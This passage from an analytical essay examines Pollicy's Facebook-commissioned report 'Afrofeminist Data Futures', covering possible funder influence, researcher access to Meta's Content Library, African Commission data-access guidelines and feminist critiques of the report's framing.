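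Researchers can also share their analysis and keep the data private. Cookson and Carlitz report that Ladysmith did this in a later project on the Colombia-Venezuela border, partly because of what its staff had learned about privacy from Meta's employees. Outsiders then can't verify the results, and verifiability is one of the four things Iyer and colleagues ask of public data. A good set of recommendations for Facebook would have identified which of these losses the movements would rather accept.

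### What African researchers can get from Meta now

In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to follow public posts. Meta now mainly offers researchers the Meta Content Library, a searchable archive of public content from Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp Channels. According to Meta, the Library includes posts from Facebook pages and groups, and from personal profiles that are verified or have at least 100 followers. It leaves out private WhatsApp chats. It also lacks public content from a few countries, which Meta does not name, while the company checks their legal requirements.

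Researchers anywhere can apply to use the Library unless they or their institution are in a jurisdiction under US, UK, EU or UN sanctions. They must belong to an academic institution or to a non-profit with research as a primary purpose or core activity, but they do not need a degree. A university department in Nairobi could qualify, and Pollicy probably could too. An activist could not apply alone, and a collective that mainly runs a shelter probably would not qualify. Many of the organisers in Pollicy's study would therefore need to work with a research institution to use the Library.

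CASD, a French data centre, has reviewed the applications since December 2025, according to Meta (2025). When the University of Michigan reviewed them before that, decisions usually took two to four weeks but sometimes up to six months, according to Bellingcat's *Meta Content Library*. Meta warns in its guide for applicants that the application site does not work on a phone.

Successful applicants can search the Library in a web browser or use code to analyse larger amounts of content. A researcher in Ghana could, for instance, collect public posts that threaten women candidates before an election and publish the totals without Meta's approval. She could not study threats in private messages, which the Library does not cover. She also could not send most of the posts to a women's group for help interpreting local slang, because users can download Facebook posts only from pages with at least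 15,000 followers or likes and from profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. This limit protects small feminist pages from mass copying, but it also makes it harder to involve participants in the analysis, which feminist methods require.

The Library might help researchers investigate the complaints about shadowbanning. According to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*, it shows how many times a post appeared on screen if that number is over 100. A researcher could compare the views of many feminist pages with those of similar pages on other subjects. A difference would be better evidence than organisers have now, though it would not prove that Meta had limited the feminist posts.

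Researchers who write code can use Meta's own computing platform for free. They can also use Michigan's Social Media Archive (SOMAR), but from January 2026 it charges 371 dollars a month, plus 1,000 dollars for a new team, according to its *FAQ*. The first year would cost 5,452 dollars, which few grassroots groups could afford.

Meta's deletion rules favour research about Europe. Every month, Meta clears the data researchers have saved on its platform, so that posts people have since deleted or hidden do not stay in circulation. This respects users' choices but makes long studies harder. SOMAR states that the deletion requirement does not apply to approved projects on systemic risks in the European Union. A team studying the harassment of women in Nigeria would normally have to collect its posts again, while a team with an approved project on the same problem in Europe could keep them.

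No public evidence links any of this to *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, though Facebook's staff may have used the report internally. Meta does not mention the report in its descriptions of the Library, and Cookson and Carlitz do not discuss it. Project17, the displacement maps and the first round of the survey all came before the report. The second round came five months after it, but repeated an existing project.

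### African demands for access

African organisations have also asked for platform data themselves. In 2023 the think tank Research ICT Africa held workshops on the subject in Nigeria, Tanzania and South Africa. Hendrix (2024), in *Can An Alliance Get Access to Platform Data for African Researchers*, reports that more than 50 media and research stakeholders then called on platforms to treat Africans as they treat researchers in other major jurisdictions. The organisers had invited Meta, Google, TikTok and X to a discussion in Cape Town, but none attended. Alison Gillwald, who directed Research ICT Africa, feared that European law would leave African researchers dependent on European partners to study their own countries.

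The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR), the African Union's human rights body, has since taken up the demand. In November 2024 it instructed its Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression to develop standards on access to data. In its 2025 *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies*, the Commission recognised the importance of African access to company data "on a par with the highest standards in other regions". Its main concern in that resolution was disinformation and similar risks, not missing data on women.

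The standards the Commission is now drafting are closer to what Pollicy's participants wanted. The draft's principles include data justice for marginalised communities, access to platform data for public interest research, and affordable access in several languages (Topsy-Sonoo, 2026, *Intersession Report*). Pollicy has had some contact with this work through its annual festival, DataFest Africa, where the Africa Freedom of Information Centre (2025) held a community discussion of the Commission's 2024 resolution. That does not show that the 2021 report influenced the draft.

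The Commission took comments until 14 July 2026. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2026) welcomed the draft but asked for it to address women, children and people with disabilities more explicitly, and to set clearer rules on African data held outside the continent. The guidelines would not bind Meta directly, so governments would have to put them into national law and enforce them. At a meeting in February 2026, an official from South Africa's information regulator said the guidelines could help countries work together when platforms refuse legal requests for data, according to Media Rights Agenda's *African Alliance on Data Access Presents Draft Guidelines to Special Rapporteur* (2026). The Special Rapporteur told the same meeting that the Commission would consider adopting a version later in the year.

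## Facebook's funding and the Afrofeminist framing

Facebook commissioned the study, which was meant to advise the company, so readers have reason to ask how much Facebook shaped the result. Only part of the answer is in the public record.

### What is known about the funding

Pollicy wrote on its archived project page that Facebook had "generously supported and commissioned" the work. The current page, *Afro Feminist Data Futures*, lists Meta as a partner. The written text of the report PDF has no funding statement.

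In the acknowledgements, Iyer and colleagues thank Mazuba Haanyama and two other people for "their support and feedback", without saying where any of them worked. A profile on the Internet Governance Forum's 2022 site lists Haanyama as Meta's head of human rights policy for Africa, the Middle East and Turkey, and describes her as a feminist activist with long experience in women's and LGBTI movements. If she already worked for Facebook in early 2021, an employee of the funder gave feedback on the research, though her advice may have drawn as much on her activism as on her job.

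Iyer later took on a role at Facebook too. TechMoran's *Facebook appoints Uganda’s Neema Iyer on its Global Women’s Safety Advisory Board* (2021) reported around the start of July that she was one of 12 women whom the company would consult on policies, products and programmes related to women's safety. The appointment shows that the relationship with Facebook continued, but it is not evidence of a conflict of interest while Iyer was writing the report, which had come out in March. Meta's *Women's safety* page lists Iyer and Irene Mwendwa, of Pollicy, among advisers who meet every quarter.

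Pollicy's pages do not give the amount of Facebook's funding, the terms of the contract or any right Facebook had to request changes before publication. They also do not link the work to a particular Facebook programme. Project17 is an obvious candidate because it dealt with gender data in the same period, but that is a guess. The editorial terms matter most because a right to veto passages would make the report's omissions much harder to trust, although a right to comment on a draft would be ordinary for commissioned research.

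Facebook's role is even easier to miss in the academic version. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Christina Gaw funded the Cambridge project behind *Feminist AI*. Johnson and Harrison refer to the Pollicy chapter in their reviews of the book, but neither mentions Facebook. Citations of the chapter should note that the research began as a Facebook commission.

### Did the money shape the research?

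Facebook's funding may have influenced the report, starting with the choice of subject. Facebook paid for a study of how companies might share data with feminist movements, when it could have paid for one on whether it should hold so much data about African women. A collective that needs outside money also has a reason not to offend a company that might hire it again, and Facebook staff may have commented on a draft. If so, the report is probably gentler on Facebook than it would have been with a funder that had no stake in the findings.

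The point about the subject is well supported, because "commissioned" suggests that Facebook wanted this question answered, even if Pollicy helped to word it. The point about incentives applies to nearly all commissioned research, so it shows nothing specific about this report. The point about staff depends on when Haanyama joined and what she said. The remaining evidence to examine is the report's text.

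Afrofeminist Data Futures criticizes Facebook, which funded it. Iyer and colleagues name Facebook, along with Amazon, Google and Uber, among the Western firms that control much of Africa's digital infrastructure. They describe how employees of the political firm Cambridge Analytica misused data from millions of Facebook users to manipulate elections in countries including Nigeria and Kenya. Their examples of shadowbanning come mostly from Instagram, which Facebook owns. They also include the view of a focus group participant who saw technology companies as part of the systems that oppress Black and brown women.

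The mention of Cambridge Analytica in "Afrofeminist Data Futures" is less reassuring on a closer reading. It appears in a list of reasons why social media data are hard for researchers to get, as an example of how sharing data can endanger users and expose companies to legal risk. The passage blames the firm's employees and does not discuss how Facebook let the data out.

The most suggestive evidence is a sentence that Iyer and colleagues leave out when they draw on the Feminist Principles of the Internet, which activists first drafted at a meeting in Malaysia in 2014. The *Principle on Privacy & Data* opens by supporting the right to privacy and full control over personal data, in words that Iyer and colleagues reuse for their Afrofeminist data future. It also calls surveillance a historical tool of patriarchy, which they repeat, citing the principles. The omitted sentence comes between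 these two and describes Facebook's business. It rejects "practices by states and private companies to use data for profit".

They may just have been condensing the text. In the same passage they write that African women resist mass data collection by corporations, so they were not avoiding the subject. The omission could have resulted from pressure from Facebook, self-censorship or ordinary editing, and nothing published so far shows which. The English edition also lacks the comparison between digital firms and colonial chartered companies, but the French and Portuguese editions include it, and a funder who objected to it is unlikely to have left it there.

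### Digital colonialism and the question Facebook asked

Iyer and colleagues use a definition of digital colonialism from a 2019 law journal article by D. Coleman, in which companies extract and control people's data, with or without explicit consent, through networks that mainly Western technology firms build and own. They argue that African governments were slow to set up data infrastructure and pass data protection laws, and that companies used this gap to make a profit, attracted by talk of the continent as a treasure trove of untapped data. They note that some scholars compare this to the colonial Scramble for Africa.

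Their two main cases fit the definition badly. SafeBoda sent data to a US firm, but it had collected the data itself. Huawei, which they say is responsible for up to 70 percent of Africa's telecommunications network, is Chinese, and it allegedly spied for the benefit of African governments. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that Western companies are not alone in extracting data. Still, the cases suggest that the harm depends less on where a company comes from than on whether anyone can hold it to account.

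The definition is also awkward for the project because, if extraction counts as colonial even when people consent to it, clearer consent forms and more open datasets will not end it. People would need some power over the networks themselves, and of the eight recommendations only the independent data centres come close to providing that. After several paragraphs on companies taking too much data, Iyer and colleagues regret that the companies do not pass more of it on, rather than demanding that they take less. They observe that the data "could be repurposed to benefit other entities", but that science, states and corporations in Africa have weak links for sharing it.

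The commission probably explains why Afrofeminist Data Futures does not conclude that Facebook should collect less data. The study set out to focus on non-commercial social media data and to recommend how social media companies could "better contribute" to African data. Within those aims it could report that sharing was difficult or that women mistrusted it, but a conclusion that Facebook should collect less would have been outside the brief. Participants in the interviews and focus groups discussed whether feminist movements should use data from profit-seeking companies at all, but none of the recommendations addresses this question.

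The study found that groups adapt to what funders will pay for. A funder can therefore influence research without censoring it, by choosing between proposals. If this happened with Pollicy, we would expect an honest report on a question that mattered more to Facebook than to the women interviewed. The report roughly fits that description, with a good deal about abuse, moderation and money, and little about which datasets anyone wanted.

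Pollicy also stood to gain from the report's call for companies to fund data training, though the advice may be sound. When Pollicy repeated the call in its summary for ICTworks, it added its own programme, Data Ladies, to the two that the report had praised.

### Why an Afrofeminist lens

Iyer and colleagues give several reasons for an Afrofeminist account of data. They write that discussions of the digital revolution usually treat African women as a vulnerable target group and seldom as people with a say in what kind of internet they get. The growing prestige of computational analysis also makes the personal accounts and indigenous knowledge that African feminists use look inferior. Following Tamale, they add that Africa's place at the geopolitical margins gives it a worldview "like no other", and that women within Africa have an even more distinctive one. They therefore argue that African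 women, as experts on their own lives, should help design the alternatives.

The Afrofeminist lens helps researchers notice things that a narrower study could miss. A researcher concerned only with biased datasets would ask whether women are missing from the data, while an Afrofeminist researcher would also ask who owns the server and whose permission a woman needed before she could answer. Iyer and colleagues point out that African women and LGBTQIA+ people have to resist surveillance not only by companies but also by their families and communities, which an account of corporate power alone would leave out.

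No published work appears to criticize the report by name. Johnson lists the chapter as an example of work in decolonial contexts, and Harrison mentions it in one sentence, approving of its vision of privacy and control. Neither assesses its evidence or theory. The objections worth considering come from debates about similar work.

### Many feminisms, and the line between African and Western

Thiel's *Techno-Ethics and Feminist AI* introduces a series of blog posts on African feminist approaches to AI. She takes up the writer Nanjala Nyabola's observation that African digital feminisms are plural, and doubts that a universal idea such as "data colonialism" can account for effects that differ by gender, class and ability. Thiel does not mention Pollicy, but her point applies to the several claims in Pollicy's report about what "African women" understand or resist.

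The best reply is that Tamale's definition starts from the diversity of African experience, so the Afrofeminist label describes a way of building theory and does not assume that everyone agrees. The interviews support this reading. The trans respondent wanted her community counted, while the focus group participant who distrusted technology companies was unsure they should collect data for women like her. Iyer and colleagues would have had a stronger answer had they presented that disagreement as a finding.

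Thiel also objects to dividing the world into African and Western. She quotes J. de Vries, who, writing about global health ethics in 2024, called such divisions "the same dualisms that drove the colonial conquest". Thiel herself criticizes scholarship that looks for authentically African concerns and so makes Africa seem distant and different. The report is open to this criticism where it claims a unique worldview, and where it builds on an interviewee's praise for a "very African way of collecting data", since people in many places gather knowledge by telling stories together.

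The University of Cape Town's *African Feminist Interventions in AI Ethics* (2025), an account of a webinar with Ololade Faniyi and Irene Mwendwa, contains a reply. It presents African feminism as a method for exposing the assumptions of global AI ethics, and it distinguishes asking for an African vision of technology from calling for cultural authenticity. The speakers were not defending the 2021 report, but their reply can be used to defend most of it. An argument about who owns the networks does not depend on a distinctively African outlook, so the report could have dropped its claim about a worldview "like no other" without losing much.

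### Borrowing from the United States

Iyer and colleagues write that data feminism offers African women a framework for building Afrofeminist data futures. They therefore take a good part of their framework from two scholars in the United States, although they want Africans to create their own theories. Nobody seems to have raised this objection in print, though it follows from the report's own premises. The closest criticism is about law and appears in a later Pollicy study, *Unlocking the power in gender data*, where Bobina (2024) reports concerns that African data protection acts copy the European Union's regulation without regard to local needs. Yet Bobina also relies on data feminism, and Pollicy's *Afro-feminist Principles in Data Governance* again pairs it with Tamale.

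Data feminism's American origin does not settle whether it fits African movements. It prioritizes local and experiential knowledge, so the framework itself gives people who use it in Kampala grounds for correcting it. For example, Pollicy's interviewees were worried about consent in the case of teenage girls, although none of the original seven principles is specifically about consent. Klein and D'Ignazio proposed a principle on it later, in 2024. Iyer and colleagues were therefore not confined to the American list, though this does not show that their study influenced the new principle.

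### Should movements refuse?

The Feminist Data Manifest-No (2019) challenges the project more deeply. Marika Cifor, Patricia Garcia and eight other scholars at universities in the United States, Canada and Britain wrote it as ten refusals, each with a matching commitment. They refuse coercive permissions, the use of people's data in perpetuity, and work "about" minoritised people that is not done with and for them. They want people to have a real option to say "no" whenever they deal with a platform. In the *why refusal* section, they follow Indigenous feminist thinkers in also refusing coercive forms of recognition, inclusion and participation.

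The Manifest-No predates Pollicy's report, so it was not a response to it. By its reasoning, though, helping Facebook share data better could make the company's data collection look more acceptable. It also casts doubt on the hope that being counted will bring a trans community recognition, if the count creates a record that a hostile state can use.

Pollicy's best defence is in the Manifest-No itself, which accepts that not everyone can safely refuse and commits to entering "ethically compromised spaces" such as industry in order to subvert them and open them up. The Angolan organiser who depends on social media to meet her audience would lose a good deal by leaving, and Facebook would go on collecting data without her. But this defence justifies working with Facebook only if the work changes something, and nothing public shows that Meta acted on the report.

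Movements could also refuse selectively. An organisation might welcome Facebook's population maps for planning a clinic but oppose any release that could help someone infer who is gay. The 2021 report does not list acceptable and unacceptable uses, although its interviews were a good opportunity to compile such a list.

### Resistance and the 2023 manifesto

One of the report's three authors soon co-wrote a study of resistance, *Where My Data At?* (Chair and Mhaka, 2022), funded by Adapt Internews. Chair and Mhaka surveyed 64 people who identified as African feminists, then worked for two weeks with ten feminists from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The ten kept diaries of a day online, searched for traces of their own data and discussed what they could do about them. Chair and Mhaka had hoped for four people from each country, but some dropped out.

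Their main theme was "forced consent". Participants relied on certain platforms for work and activism, so they felt unable to reject the terms. Africans also do not always have the legal protection that others have. The privacy policy of Zambia's national broadcaster stated that European residents could see, correct or delete their data, but did not make clear whether Zambians could. Chair and Mhaka described their feminist principles as opposed to states and companies using data "for their own gains", which is close to the sentence missing in 2021. They called for awareness campaigns, records of harm, seats for feminists where decisions are made, and an African Feminist Data Manifesto, but they did not tell anyone to leave the platforms.

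Participants in Pollicy's 2023 festival produced something like it, a manifesto in which they support full control over personal data and reject the use of data for profit by "states, developers and private companies". This restores the missing sentence almost word for word. Other lines closely match the Manifest-No, including one on how patterns of exploitation "produce differential vulnerabilities" for communities. The participants also reject what they call the "colonization system of funding" and ask donors for flexible, lasting support, but they do not say whether movements should take money from technology companies.

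The manifesto's demand that "Data Sovereignty should be eliminated!" is puzzling, because it appears beside the call for full personal control and a commitment to lobby governments for data centres in Africa. Data sovereignty usually means that a country or people governs the data about it, and domestic data centres are a common way to pursue it. The participants may have meant that states should not override individuals, or they may have meant data colonialism, since the lines that follow concern exploitation. The manifesto does not define the term, so governments and companies cannot tell what they should do. According to the University of Cape Town, Faniyi and Mwendwa used sovereignty in a positive sense in the 2025 webinar, to cover not only owning or controlling data but also who gets to imagine and define technological futures.

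### The 2024 study and the Hewlett grant

Bobina studied Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya and Zambia through 12 interviews and four focus groups. The study is more open about its method than the 2021 report. Bobina names thematic analysis as the technique, labels quotations by country and warns that the findings do not generalise to the whole continent. Iyer and Chair were among the reviewers.

Bobina writes more directly about Meta, citing the case that content moderators brought in Kenya, and calls today's digital infrastructure extractivist because users produce the data while companies and governments get most of the value. One Kenyan respondent also raised a problem for the 2021 report's call for open public data, which is that foreign firms may use the data to build products and sell them to the governments that published it. Bobina still wants companies to contribute, for instance through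 jobs, training and investment that fills gaps in data.

The study lists no funder. The Hewlett Foundation's *For Support To A Project On Gender Data Governance In Africa* (2022) records a $150,000 grant to Pollicy, awarded on 16 November 2022 for 15 months. The grant was for work with My Data Rights comparing how governments handle gender data in the same four countries. It very likely paid for the study, since the partners, countries, subject and dates all match.

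Hewlett had its own aims, as its grant was one of a group of grants meant to help African governments balance good uses of data with privacy. Bobina herself warns that donors from the global North bring their own biases. The change of funder could account for the sharper language about Meta, but so could the new author, a brief centred on governments, or the Kenyan court rulings that came after the 2021 report.
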